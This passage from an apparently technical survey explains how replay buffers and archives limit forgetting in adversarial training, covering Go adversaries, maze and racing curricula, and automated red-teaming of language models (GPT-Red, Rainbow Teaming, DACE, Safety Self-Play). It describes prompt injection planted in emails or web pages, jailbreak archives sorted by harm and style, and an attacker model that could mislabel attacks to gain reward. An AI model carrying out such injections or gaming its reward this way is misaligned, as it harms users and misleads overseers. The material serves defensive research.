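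Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defenders. The computation needed to find new attacks was therefore a greater limitation than the difficulty of retaining old defences. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversaries did poorly even against the defenders they had trained to beat, which may have left the next defenders with little useful practice.

### Attackers and defenders in GPT-Red

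Language models face a wider range of attacks than Go programs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained one language model to attack others. The attacking model mainly looks for *prompt injections*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the target model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.

In each training game, the system picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker can insert text. The attacker can try several versions on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the planted instruction, and the defender earns one if it ignores the instruction and finishes the original task. Invalid attacks earn nothing. Reinforcement learning then updates both sides at the same time, instead of in turns as in the Go study.

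In a controlled run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to the defender learning to resist one strategy and the attacker moving on to another. The success rate alone can't establish this, because it could also recover if an old attack started to work again. But they also found that simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones later, which fits their explanation.

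When saved attackers were also tested against saved defenders, later attackers did better against almost all defender checkpoints, so improving against the newest defender didn't make the attacker worse against older ones. As in Go, it may have beaten the older defenders with new methods.

This comparison tests only whether the attacker kept its ability. To test whether the defender kept its own, engineers would have to rerun early attacks on each later defender. The closest evidence is that the defenders' average score on separate prompt-injection tests rose fairly steadily during training. This makes widespread forgetting unlikely, but an average can rise even if the defender loses its defence against one type of attack.

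OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, one of its public models. After the researchers corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. It therefore hadn't forgotten how to resist any of those attacks, though it may have forgotten how to resist others. The result also needs independent confirmation, because OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defenders and ran the evaluation itself.

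In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of strategies that worked against that opponent. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that didn't learn. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat themselves.

The researchers therefore trained the attacker against many defenders that resisted different kinds of attack, so no single strategy could beat them all. In one demonstration, the attacker faced nine frozen defenders. When the researchers tried each successful attack on the other eight defenders, it often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

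More varied attacks should also reduce forgetting, because they keep exercising more of the defender's defences. Wallace and colleagues don't test this effect separately. Other systems deliberately keep old material in training, with DACE and Safety Self-Play replaying old attacks and CoER using historical opponents.

### When old skills were lost

The cases with severe forgetting differ most clearly from those without it in how much old practice the training data included. The right amount probably depends on the game. Choosing the runner's opponent at random from the two preserved most of its ordinary skill, but KataGo often lost much of its strength even when self-play made up 80% of its data.

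The evidence is less direct for old attacks. The nine Go defenders kept their defences with all the old games available, but nobody ran a comparison without those games. Researchers could repeat the nine rounds from the same starting network and delete the games against earlier adversaries at the start of each round, while keeping the self-play games, learning rate and amount of training the same. If a₁ to a₈ started to win again only in that run, the old games had prevented those attacks from returning.

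## Level replay buffers

The nine Go defenders could still train on their earliest games because KataGo's data window happened to be long enough. Designers of curricula made of levels often deliberately add a *level replay buffer*, a list of levels that the teacher can give the agent again. The best-known method for filling and using this list, Prioritized Level Replay, makes agents better at levels they have never seen. It is less reliable at keeping agents practicing old skills, because it tends to discard a level once the agent has mastered it.

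### A teacher without a memory

PAIRED, described in the first section, has no such list. Its teacher is a neural network that keeps no record of the levels it builds, so if the robot forgets how to get through plain doors, the teacher can respond only by learning to build them again. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a teacher adapts slowly because it changes only through gradient updates.

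They also found that the teacher's reward oscillated mildly on mazes. It fell as the protagonist adapted, then rose when the teacher found new layouts that only the antagonist handled well. This resembles cycling, but we can't tell from rewards alone whether the teacher had gone back to earlier layouts.

In the car-racing runs, PAIRED's protagonists ended up so weak that they could "no longer" drive the original, simpler tracks. This wording suggests they had lost a skill, but Mediratta and colleagues describe a protagonist that never learned to drive simple tracks. Testing early checkpoints on those tracks would show which description fits a given run.

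### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a teacher that doesn't learn to build levels. It takes them from a random generator and keeps a list of those worth playing again. Each entry can be as small as the random seed that produced the level. The method repeats five steps:

1. Choose at random between a new level and a stored one.
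2. Draw a new level from the generator, or draw a stored one using the formula below.
3. Let the agent play the level and update its policy.
4. Give the level a score that estimates how much the agent could still learn from it, and record the time.
5. Add a new level to the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, find the stored level with the lowest chance of replay and replace it if the new level has a higher score.

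The score in step 4 is the average size of the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it got. The agent expects to pass a level it has mastered and to fail one far beyond its ability, so the gap is small in both cases. The gap is largest on levels the agent can solve sometimes but not yet reliably.

Step 5 matters only when the supply of levels is unlimited. In most of the 2020 experiments, the agent trained on a fixed set, such as 200 levels of a video game, and the teacher never removed any.

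### The sampling formula

The chance of replaying stored level i combines two terms:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × score term + ρ × staleness term

score term = (1/rank of i)^(1/β) / sum of the same quantity over all stored levels

staleness term = (c − Cᵢ) / sum of the same quantity over all stored levels

The level with the highest score has rank 1. A lower temperature β makes the teacher favour high-ranked levels more strongly. The clock c counts episodes, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the agent last played level i. ρ is the weight given to staleness.

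The staleness term counters the stale scores described earlier by bringing neglected levels back for a new measurement.

Suppose the buffer holds four levels, the clock is at 100 and ρ is 0.3.

| Rank | Last played | Staleness term | Score term, β = 1 | Chance of replay, β = 1 | Score term, β = 0.1 | Chance of replay, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 3% | 48% | 34% | 99.9% | 71% |
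| 2 | 95 | 6% | 24% | 19% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 | 90 | 13% | 16% | 15% | almost 0 | 4% |
| 4 | 40 | 78% | 12% | 32% | almost 0 | 23% |

With β = 1, the lowest-ranked level would get 12% of replays from its score alone, and staleness raises its share to 32%. With β = 0.1, it gets 23%, nearly all of it from staleness.

The published experiments mostly use low temperatures. The 2020 paper set β to 0.1, with ρ at 0.3 for mazes and 0.1 for the video games of the Procgen benchmark. With ρ = 0.1, the fourth level's chance falls to 8%. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues set both β and ρ to 0.3 for mazes, which would give the fourth level a 24% chance. For car racing, they chose β = 1 and ρ = 0.7, but used the scores themselves instead of ranks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from 2026, still uses the same formula.

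On Procgen, agents improved only when the teacher used both terms. Sampling by score or staleness alone did considerably worse than choosing levels uniformly at random. The 2020 paper argues that staleness helps by keeping the scores up to date. It could also have helped by giving agents extra practice on neglected levels, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

In a large buffer, staleness is almost the only way a low-ranked level can return. The 2021 maze experiments had room for 4,000 levels, half of all episodes were replays, and staleness accounted for 30% of those. A typical low-ranked level would therefore return about once every

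4,000 / (0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 27,000 episodes

if it stayed in the buffer. With 200 fixed levels and ρ = 0.1, the interval is about 2,000 episodes once the agent has seen every level. Making the buffer larger leaves room for more old levels but lengthens the wait between visits to each one.

### Which level leaves the buffer

The teacher removes the level with the lowest chance of replay, which depends on staleness as well as score, so a mastered level is not always removed first despite its low score. In the example with β = 0.1, the second-ranked level has the lowest chance, 2%, because the agent played it recently. A new level must beat that level's score to enter the buffer, so one that would have ranked third is rejected while the two lowest-scoring levels stay.

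Staleness keeps a mastered level in the buffer only until its next visit. Suppose the fourth level is the plain door, and the teacher offers it at step 100. The robot passes, so the door keeps the lowest score. At step 101, its staleness is 1 and its chance of replay is 1.4%, the lowest in the buffer, so the next new level with a higher score will replace it.

If the robot had failed and the score had risen, the door would have stayed in the buffer and the robot would have practised it. The buffer can therefore catch forgetting that has happened by the time of the visit, but not forgetting that starts later, because by then the door is probably gone.

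The random generator partly makes up for this. If 1% of new levels have a plain door and half of all episodes use new levels, the robot will meet a plain door about once every 200 episodes, far more often than the buffer would return to one stored door. The buffer matters more for unusual levels, such as a particular arrangement of doors and obstacles that the generator produces once in ten million levels.

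Buffer size can also affect performance on unseen levels. The 2020 paper tested several sizes with an unlimited supply of mazes. Size made little difference on one task. On another, in which the agent had to find keys and clear obstacles, smaller buffers led to worse performance, and with a buffer of only 500 levels the method lost its advantage over random sampling.

### Training only on replayed levels

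The robust version of Prioritized Level Replay, from the 2021 paper, changes step 3. The agent still plays new levels and the teacher scores them, but the agent learns only from replayed levels.

Training on less data sounds wasteful, but there is a theoretical reason for it. Suppose the highest and lowest possible returns differ by B, and a share p of episodes are replays that maximise regret. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, an agent that also learns from random levels can have a worst-case regret up to

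2B(1 − p)

above the minimum. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the episodes are replays, this limit is 1. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee is empty.

They also construct an example where random levels do harm. Each of two rare levels needs a specialist policy, which scores 1 on that level and 0 on every other. Two compromise policies each score about a half on one rare level, 0 on the other and about a quarter on the common levels. An agent that picks between the specialists at random has a worst-case regret of 0.5. If half of its training levels are random, it scores higher in training by picking between the compromises instead, and its worst-case regret rises to almost 0.75.

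Leaving random levels out of the updates removes this pull towards common levels. The guarantee then matches PAIRED's, which also holds only at equilibrium.

The change could weaken retention. Under the original method, the robot gets some practice from every random room with a plain door. Under the robust version, the robot is only tested in that room, and practises there only if the level scores high enough to enter the buffer. This should work if levels that require a lost skill reliably score high.

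### Editing stored levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduces ACCEL, which adds a level editor to robust Prioritized Level Replay. After the agent trains on a stored level, the teacher edits that level, and the agent first plays the edited version without learning from it. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so a small change to a useful level often produces another useful one.

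Editing levels could preserve old skills in a way that storing separate levels doesn't. If an edit adds a moving obstacle to a room with a narrow door, the robot still has to go through the door to finish the level. But a later edit could widen or remove the door, and nothing in the method prevents this.

Levels descended from a few ancestors can also dominate the buffer. One experiment in a small grid world with lava compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no new random levels with one of 10,000 that did. In the smaller buffer, many more of the top-scoring levels descended from ten ancestors, and the agent trained with it did worse on test levels. The buffers differed in both size and the supply of new random levels, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

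### What the scores measure

All of these methods rely on the score to identify levels that need practice. The robust version and ACCEL estimate regret in one of two ways. *Positive value loss* counts only the moments when the agent does better than predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC), the estimate from the first section, is the best return so far minus the expected return.

*No Regrets* tested both estimates in a simulated navigation task, in which a robot senses distances to nearby walls and must reach a goal. The experimenters used an agent trained with Prioritized Level Replay and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. They compared each level's estimated regret with the agent's success rate on that level.

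MaxMC rose slightly with success rate, although real regret falls as success rises. It did not correlate with learnability, which favours levels the agent sometimes solves. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. The analysis used the best run of one method in one environment, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

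The paper suggests that the agent's predictions may be the cause, because a robot that sees only nearby walls can't judge how hard a level will be. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, the agent makes a single prediction at the start, and it has solved the level at least once before. The table includes the absolute error, which is the score from the 2020 paper.

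| Situation | Real regret | Absolute error | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes, expects 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always passes, expects 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always fails after a relapse, still expects 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always fails after a relapse, expects 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent has mastered the level but underestimates its own performance, so all three scores prioritize the level for practice the agent doesn't need.

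The third row is more worrying for retention. The robot has forgotten how to get through the door but still expects to pass, because it hasn't failed there yet. When it fails, the result is worse than expected, which adds nothing to positive value loss and barely affects MaxMC. The door therefore gets a low score on the visit that should have revealed the relapse. The visit also resets the staleness that had protected the door, so the teacher may soon remove it. Absolute error would be high on this visit, but it falls to zero once the robot has learned to expect failure.

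Real estimates average over many steps, and forgetting would probably change the agent's predictions as well as its actions, so real cases should be less clear-cut. Engineers could check this by scoring levels they know the agent has forgotten.

Poor estimates may even have helped retention by accident. If the scores send the agent back to levels it has already mastered, it gets extra practice on old skills. Better scores would make training more efficient but could remove this practice.

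*No Regrets* proposes a different method, Sampling for Learnability. With its default settings, the teacher tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps a list of the 1,000 with the highest learnability. After 50 policy updates, it replaces the whole list. Half of the training levels come from the list and half are random.

The paper reports that this method outperformed Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL in all four environments. A teacher can therefore do well on unseen levels with a buffer that lasts only 50 updates, so good results on unseen levels are not evidence that a buffer works as a long-term memory.

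### Scoring levels by parameter change

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much it changes the agent's weights. The agent plays the level and makes a trial update, and the score is

score = ‖new weights − old weights‖² / α

where α is the step size. If the update is one small step along the gradient g, the weights move by αg. The Taylor expansion from the section on forgetting then gives

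improvement on the level ≈ g · αg = α‖g‖²

which equals the score. For example, a gradient of length 2 and a step size of 0.01 move the weights by 0.02, so the score and the expected improvement are both 0.04.

Yuan and colleagues describe this derivation as idealised because their agents learn with a more complicated rule. They present the score as a way to avoid errors in the agent's predictions. But the learning rule uses those predictions to calculate the update, so some of the errors can still affect the score.

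PACE should react more strongly than positive value loss to the relapse in the table's third row, because an unexpected failure usually produces a large update. But if a robot always fails on a level and its value estimate already predicts failure, the update would be small, and PACE could score the level as low as one the robot had mastered.

The score also measures only the size of the update, so an obstacle room that changes the weights a lot could score high even if that change makes the robot worse at doors.

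When the buffer is full, PACE removes the level with the lowest score, so staleness doesn't protect a mastered level as it does in Prioritized Level Replay. Yuan and colleagues include staleness sampling because, they say, agents can forget levels they rarely replay. Their main experiments compare PACE with other methods, not with a version without staleness sampling.

### Results on unseen levels

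In the 2020 experiments on 16 Procgen games, agents trained with Prioritized Level Replay scored 28% higher on unseen levels than agents trained on uniformly sampled levels. The improvement was statistically significant in ten of the games. Combining Prioritized Level Replay with a method that alters the game's images during training raised the improvement to 76%.

The next table gives average results for later methods on unseen levels. The first two rows come from the 2021 paper and the last two from the ACCEL paper, so the maze rows use different test sets and measures.

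| Test | Random levels | PAIRED | Original replay | Robust replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, average return | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – |
| Formula One tracks, average return | 341 | 19 | 408 | 534 | – |
| Mazes, success rate | 62% | 39% | – | 71% | 90% |
| Two-legged walker, average return | 61 | −3 | – | 103 | 203 |

On the racing tracks, the robust version did better than the original despite making half as many policy updates. But the advantage of replay depends on the generator. When Jiang and colleagues allowed twice as many blocks in the training mazes, agents trained only on random levels solved nearly all the test mazes.

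Jiang and colleagues also gave each of PAIRED's two agents a replay buffer and trained them only on replayed levels. The average return on the racing tracks rose from 19 to 293, still below the 341 from training on random levels. This is the closest comparison of a teacher with and without a memory, but it introduced the buffers and the replay-only training together, so it can't separate their effects. It also tested the agent on new tracks, not on tracks it could previously drive.

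PACE had a success rate of 96.4% on unseen mazes, compared with 80.8% for the best alternative. Yuan and colleagues calculated these rates by averaging the middle half of the results. In Craftax, a survival game with a much larger world, PACE scored 0.694, only slightly above the next best score of 0.618, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

### Evidence on retention

None of these experiments retests agents on levels that have left the buffer. They measure generalisation to new levels, so whether the buffers prevent forgetting remains largely untested. The experiment by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, described earlier, gives reason to doubt that they do, because the agent lost much of its skill at medium puzzles even though it kept its stored levels throughout.

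Some results suggest that agents keep basic skills. In one maze task from the 2020 paper, the teacher shifted towards mazes with more rooms as training went on. The final test drew equally on mazes with one, two, three and four rooms, and the agent's average return was 0.81. If the agent had completely forgotten any of the four types, the average could not have exceeded 0.75. But this task used a fixed set of training levels, so the teacher had never removed the easy ones.

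ACCEL's walker started on easy terrain and moved to much harder terrain, but at the end it still scored 318 on an easy course, slightly more than the robust replay agent's 304. Walking on hard terrain uses most of the skills needed on easy terrain, so the agent probably kept practising them throughout.

The experimenters also traced 20 mazes from ACCEL's late buffer back to their ancestors in a much earlier buffer, and tested four checkpoints on every generation. The last checkpoint did well on almost all of them, including the early mazes. This test comes closest to rerunning old levels, but it covers only early mazes whose descendants were still in the late buffer. The agent had kept training on those descendants, and forgetting is more likely on levels whose whole family has disappeared from the buffer.

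## Failure archives and the choice of what to practise again

A level buffer can fill up with near copies of the same few levels. An archive organised by kind of failure avoids this by reserving space for each kind, but engineers still have to decide which stored failures the agent should practise and when a failure counts as fixed. Two recent training systems for language models delete an attack soon after the model starts to resist it, so the attack could later start working again without being detected.

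### One case for each kind of failure

MAP-Elites, a search method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, stores its results in a grid. For the robot, the rows could be door widths and the columns door angles, and each cell would hold the door of that type that the robot fails at most often. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored door and change it slightly.
2. Use the new door's width and angle to find its cell.
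3. Measure how often the robot fails at it.
4. Store the new door if the cell is empty or if the robot fails at it more often than at the door already there.

A list of the hundred hardest doors might contain only narrow, angled ones, because these may be much harder than wide, straight ones. The grid also keeps a wide, straight door, so a robot that practises on doors from every cell gets some training on each type.

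Rainbow Teaming (2024), the search method behind Samvelyan's work on unsafe prompts, applies this idea to language models. Its grid sorts attacks by type of harm and by style, such as slang, role play or misspelling. A more effective attack replaces a weaker one in the same cell. The fine-tuning described in the first section used data from this search, but there was only one round, so it can't show whether training on later attacks would undo the fix.

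The grid discards a case when a stronger one falls in the same cell. Suppose the robot fails 70% of the time at a narrow, angled door because of its raised sill. The search then finds a slightly narrower door at the same angle, without a sill, where the robot fails 80% of the time. The second door replaces the first in the grid, and the robot gets no more practice with sills. A third axis for sill height would keep both doors, but engineers can add it only if they already know that sills matter. Each extra axis also multiplies the number of cells to fill.

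Scores in the grid also go out of date. After training, the robot might fail at the stored door only 5% of the time, but the grid would still list it at 80%. A new door with a 30% failure rate would then not replace it, even though the new door is now harder. The engineers therefore have to retest the whole grid after each round of training. Even then, the grid records only the hardest known case of each kind, so they need a separate log to recheck every past failure.

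### Many cases for each kind

DACE, Yu and colleagues' system for training a language model against an evolving attacker, avoids overwriting. Its archive holds up to 4,000 successful attacks in a grid of 120 cells, which combines 12 categories of harm with the ten attack styles of Rainbow Teaming. A full archive therefore averages about 33 attacks per cell.

Since no cell has reserved space, the archive could still fill up with one kind of attack. DACE therefore pays the attacking model a bonus for variety, based on the archive's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the attacks are spread over the cells:

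bonus = entropy gained by adding this attack / largest gain that any cell would give

An attack in the emptiest cell earns a bonus of 1, while one in an overfull cell lowers the entropy and earns nothing. The attacker gets only half the bonus if its attack fails.

In a run without this bonus, the archive covered about 35% of the cells at the end of training, compared with all of them in the full system. The attacker labels its own attacks, so it could in principle mislabel one as belonging to a rare cell to get a larger bonus. Yu and colleagues used a separate classifier to check 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Both of its labels matched the attacker's about 95% of the time.

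### Ranking failures in Safety Self-Play

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, describe Safety Self-Play, in which one language model both writes attacks and responds to them. A judge, which is another language model, grades each response from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The defender's reward is

r = (5 − grade) / 4

The system stores an attack if r is below 0.5, which means a grade of 4 or 5. It also keeps a separate store of goals for which the attacker failed to write a working attack. To choose what the defender should practise, it ranks the stored attacks by

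priority = (1 − r) + c √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the reward at the latest test, n is the number of times the system has replayed the attack, and c is √2. The first term favours attacks that still do the most damage, and the second favours attacks the system has rarely replayed. The paper defines N as the number of stored attacks in one place and as the total number of replays in another.

With N = 80, roughly the size at which the store levels off, the rule gives these priorities:

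| Latest grade | Earlier replays | First term | Second term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.96 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 2.46 |

The first term can only be 0.75 or 1, because the system deletes attacks with lower grades. In this example, a complete failure counts for about as much as one fewer replay. The rule therefore mostly replays the stored attacks in turn.

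Wang and colleagues compared the full method with a version without replay and one that replayed randomly chosen stored attacks. The next table gives the success rates of GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to find text that makes the model comply.

| Model | No replay | Random replay | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
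| Vicuna-7B | 9.8% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Mistral3-8B | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |

Random replay lowered the success rate by about one percentage point on every model. The ranking rule then more than halved the remaining rate on Qwen and Llama but didn't help on Vicuna or Mistral. Against five other types of attack, the full method usually did better than random replay. However, the paper gives the success rate of one of these attacks on Vicuna as 5.1% in one table and 10.1% in another.

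These tests used attacks from outside the training run, so they measure general robustness. A model could do well on them even if it had lost some of its earlier fixes. The experiment didn't retest the attacks the system had deleted.

Wang and colleagues also plot the rewards during training. Without replay, the attacker's and defender's rewards swung in opposite directions around 0.5, which they attribute to forgetting. But the two rewards for any exchange add up to 1 by definition, so one must fall when the other rises, and the swings alone can't show whether the cause was forgetting, cycling or the attacker finding new methods. With replay, both rewards rose over time. Both can't rise on the same set of exchanges, so the increase must partly reflect results on the replayed cases.

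### Counting successes and failures in DACE

Safety Self-Play replaces an attack's old result with its latest one, so one lucky refusal can decide its score. DACE instead keeps two counts for each attack, s for successes and f for failures. A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0, because it has just succeeded. Each time the system replays it, the defender writes four responses. If the judge finds any of them unsafe, s goes up by 1. Otherwise, f goes up by 1. The estimated chance of success is

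(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

which is 2/3 for a new attack. The added 1 and 2 stand for a starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. At the start of each round of training, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, so old results gradually lose weight as the defender changes.

The counts also show how uncertain the estimate is. An attack with one success and one failure and an attack with ten of each both have an estimated success rate of 50%, but the first could easily have a true rate of 20% or 80%. DACE accounts for this with *Thompson sampling*. For each attack, it draws a random success rate from the range that the counts make plausible, and it replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws alongside 64 new ones. Attacks with uncertain estimates sometimes get a high draw, so the system tests them again.

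### Whether DACE's replay preserves old defences

Yu and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders. Attackers from earlier rounds succeeded at most 1.88% of the time against later defenders, so the trained model showed little sign of forgetting. However, the tests covered only the full system, and the defender might have kept its skills even without replay. The nine Go defenders may have kept theirs without it because new attacks exercised old defences.

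A second experiment does compare runs with and without replay. For each run, the researchers took 4,000 attacks archived around a given training step and retried them on that run's final defender.

| When the attacks entered the archive | Success without replay | Success with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Around step 100 | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| Around step 200 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Around step 300 | 12.8% | 8.1% |

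The first column of results is good evidence of forgetting. Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best against the final defender, although the attacker should have been weakest when it generated them. With replay, the age of the attacks made little difference to how well they worked.

The size of the effect is less certain. The experiment used one run of each kind, and the 24.5% and the 7.3% come from different sets of attacks because each run had its own. The final defender in the replay run had also trained on some of the attacks in its test, so part of its advantage could be memorisation. Without results from just after the defender learned to resist each set, a forgetting score can't be calculated, and some of the attacks may never have been fixed. A better test would give both runs the same attacks, hold some out of training, and test the defenders at every checkpoint.

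DACE's own statistic F would probably miss the problem here, because it compares these rates with those from when the attacks were found.

Other results suggest that replay depends on a varied archive and may do little good if the archive contains many versions of the same attack. Yu and colleagues switched parts of DACE on and off and measured the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a public set of adversarial prompts. MAGIC, an earlier system without replay or a grid, had a rate of 19.8%. Adding replay alone lowered it by 2 points, hardly more than the 1.6-point standard deviation of MAGIC's results over three runs. Adding replay to a system that already had the grid and the variety bonus lowered the rate from 16.0% to 6.8%.

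These results also depend on the choice of judge, and the judge that scored them had also supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the rate was 25.7% for DACE and 26.2% for MAGIC, so DACE lost almost all of its advantage on this test. With a third judge, WildGuard, the rates were 25.7% and 46.7%. The comparison of old attacks would be worth repeating with judges that played no part in training.

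### When a fixed failure leaves the archive

DACE deletes an attack when its estimated chance of success is below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2. Suppose the system replays a new attack once per round and the defender resists it each time.

| Moment | s | f | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack enters the archive | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| After the first refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
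| After the second refusal | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

After the first refusal, the estimate is still above the threshold of 0.45. After the second, the counts add up to 2.71 and the estimate is below the threshold, so DACE deletes the attack. One of the paper's appendices confirms that two refusals are enough, but another gives later deletion points that don't fit the rule. An attack with a longer record lasts longer, so one that had succeeded once per round for five rounds would take five refusals in a row to delete.

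Resisting an attack in two replays is weak evidence that the failure is fixed. If an attack still works on 10% of responses, the defender will resist it in all four responses of a replay about 66% of the time, and in two replays in a row about 43% of the time. DACE would therefore delete about 43% of such attacks after their first two replays, even if the defender didn't change.

An attack can also stop being practised before it is deleted. Suppose the archive is full and every other attack in it is new. At each step, a new attack has a 0.8% chance of being among the 32 highest draws. For an attack with one success and one refusal, the chance is about 0.005%, because its draw rarely beats so many others. Yu and colleagues point out that old attacks become more likely to be retested as their counts decay, but in this example the chance is still only about 0.03% after five rounds without a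 replay. The difference should be smaller in a real archive, where many other attacks also have mixed records.

Safety Self-Play deletes attacks even sooner, after a single response with a reward of 0.5 or more. A response with a grade of 3 earns exactly 0.5, but the paper's final evaluation counts that grade as a successful attack. The system can therefore delete a case as resolved when the evaluation would count the same response as a failure. Very few attacks from the early stages remain in the store at the end of training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has solved the deleted ones. It shows that the model gave an acceptable response to each of them once, but the system doesn't check whether it still does.

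There is a reasonable argument for deleting solved attacks, since practising on them uses training time and, as Yu and colleagues note, removing one attack doesn't remove its cell from the grid. The attacker can still write new attacks of that kind, and it earns a larger bonus for them because the deletion leaves the cell emptier. If the defender forgets how to resist role play, for example, the bonus encourages the attacker to try role play again, which may expose the weakness. But the attacker may use a different sort of role play and miss the old weakness, or find it only long after the defender has relapsed.

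### A permanent test sample

Developers can stop training on a fixed failure but keep it in the archive and continue testing for it. Stored attacks are short pieces of text, so keeping them takes very few resources compared with training. Most of the work is in generating and judging responses to them, and testing only a small sample can limit this.

Engineers could add such a sample to DACE in this way:

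1. When the defender has resisted an attack in several tests, move the attack to a second store instead of deleting it.
2. Reserve five of these attacks from each cell as a permanent test sample, and never train on them.
3. After every round, test the defender on the sample and record the failure rate for each style and category.
4. If a rate rises clearly above its lowest earlier value, put attacks of that kind from the second store back into training.
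5. Stop when the failure rate on the sample has come back down.

With 120 cells, the sample would hold 600 attacks. Answering each one once would add 600 responses per round, about a tenth of the 5,760 that DACE's defender writes in training. Each of the ten styles would have 60 test attacks. A defender that normally fails on 5% of them would average three failures. A rule that restarts practice at nine failures would give a false alarm in about 0.3% of tests and would almost always catch a rise in the failure rate to 25%.

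The failure rate on the whole sample would be a poor trigger. If one style's failure rate rises from 5% to 25% and the others stay the same, the total rises by only 2 points, which is close to the noise for 600 responses. A single cell would also be a poor trigger, because five attacks are too few to distinguish a relapse from chance. Engineers who need to monitor particular cells, such as those for the most dangerous requests, should allocate more attacks to them.

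This approach resembles the bidirectional learning-progress rule used in Minecraft training, which gave an item more practice when its success rate fell. The permanent sample adds a fixed reference, so engineers can also detect a decline too slow to show up in a recent average. But the sample can reveal only the return of known failures. Engineers still have to search for new variants, and after years of use the sample may come to represent attacks that nobody tries any more.

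### Replay that grows as forgetting appears

No published work has tested such a sample in an adversarial curriculum, but a recent method for training language models on new text works in a similar way. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models already trained on general text and trained them further on legal or German text. To limit forgetting, engineers usually mix in a fixed share of the old text, but the right share is hard to know in advance.

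Their method lets old and new text compete for places in each training batch. The score of a piece of text depends on the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better:

score of old text = loss now − loss of the original model
score of new text = loss now − loss of a model specialised in the new text

The first score measures how much the model has forgotten, and the second measures how much it still has to learn. At each step, the method scores twice as many texts as it needs, with equal numbers of old and new ones, and trains on the half with the highest scores. For example, an old text whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.3 scores 0.3, so it takes priority over a new text on which the model's loss is 2.6 and the specialist's is 2.5, which scores 0.1.

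At the start, the model was identical to the original, so all old text scored zero and the model trained almost entirely on new text. As the model began to forget and had less left to learn, the share of old text grew, to between 19% and 32% towards the end of training. The method also favoured the kinds of old text the model was most prone to forget. When a 12-billion-parameter model trained on German, these kinds appeared in training up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the old text would suggest.

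Thede and colleagues also tested whether the timing and choice of replay mattered, or only the amount. In comparison runs, they kept the average share of old text the same as in the full method but fixed the share in advance. Some of these runs also used the full method's scores to choose texts within each group. Models trained with the full method forgot substantially less and learned the new text better, so the improvement came from adapting the share to the model during training.

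When the model Qwen3.5-9B trained on German, its scores on general tasks fell by 3.9 points with a fixed share of 32%, compared with 6.1 points with Replay on Demand. The fixed share also left the model slightly worse at German than Replay on Demand did. An engineer who cares much more about keeping old skills than about learning new ones may therefore still prefer a large fixed share.

Unlike DACE and Safety Self-Play, this method does not remove old text when the model masters it. Half of the candidates at every step are old, so the method keeps measuring retention even when it selects no old text for training.

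The results are weaker evidence about defences against attacks, for several reasons. The old text stayed the same, and no opponent was looking for weaknesses. A model's loss on a text is also an exact number that changes gradually, whereas its response to an attack can vary from one attempt to the next. To measure small declines, a defender would have to test each attack many times or test many attacks of the same kind.

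Engineers would also need to compare the model with its best checkpoint since each fix. Replay on Demand compares it with the version from before the new training, which for attacks is the version that failed, so this comparison would miss relapses just as F does.

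## Training against past opponents

When both sides learn, a frozen copy of an old opponent is better to train against than a stored attack because the copy can react to the agent. An agent that trains against many such copies has to beat the older ones as well as the newest. This remedy for cycling builds on fictitious play, a method from 1951.

### Ten plays of rock-paper-scissors

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed, each player counts how often the opponent has made each choice and plays the best response to those totals. The player treats the opponent as if they pick at random from their own past choices.

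Suppose two players both start with rock. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If two choices are equally good, a player picks the one they didn't just play. The players have seen the same history, so they always make the same choice.

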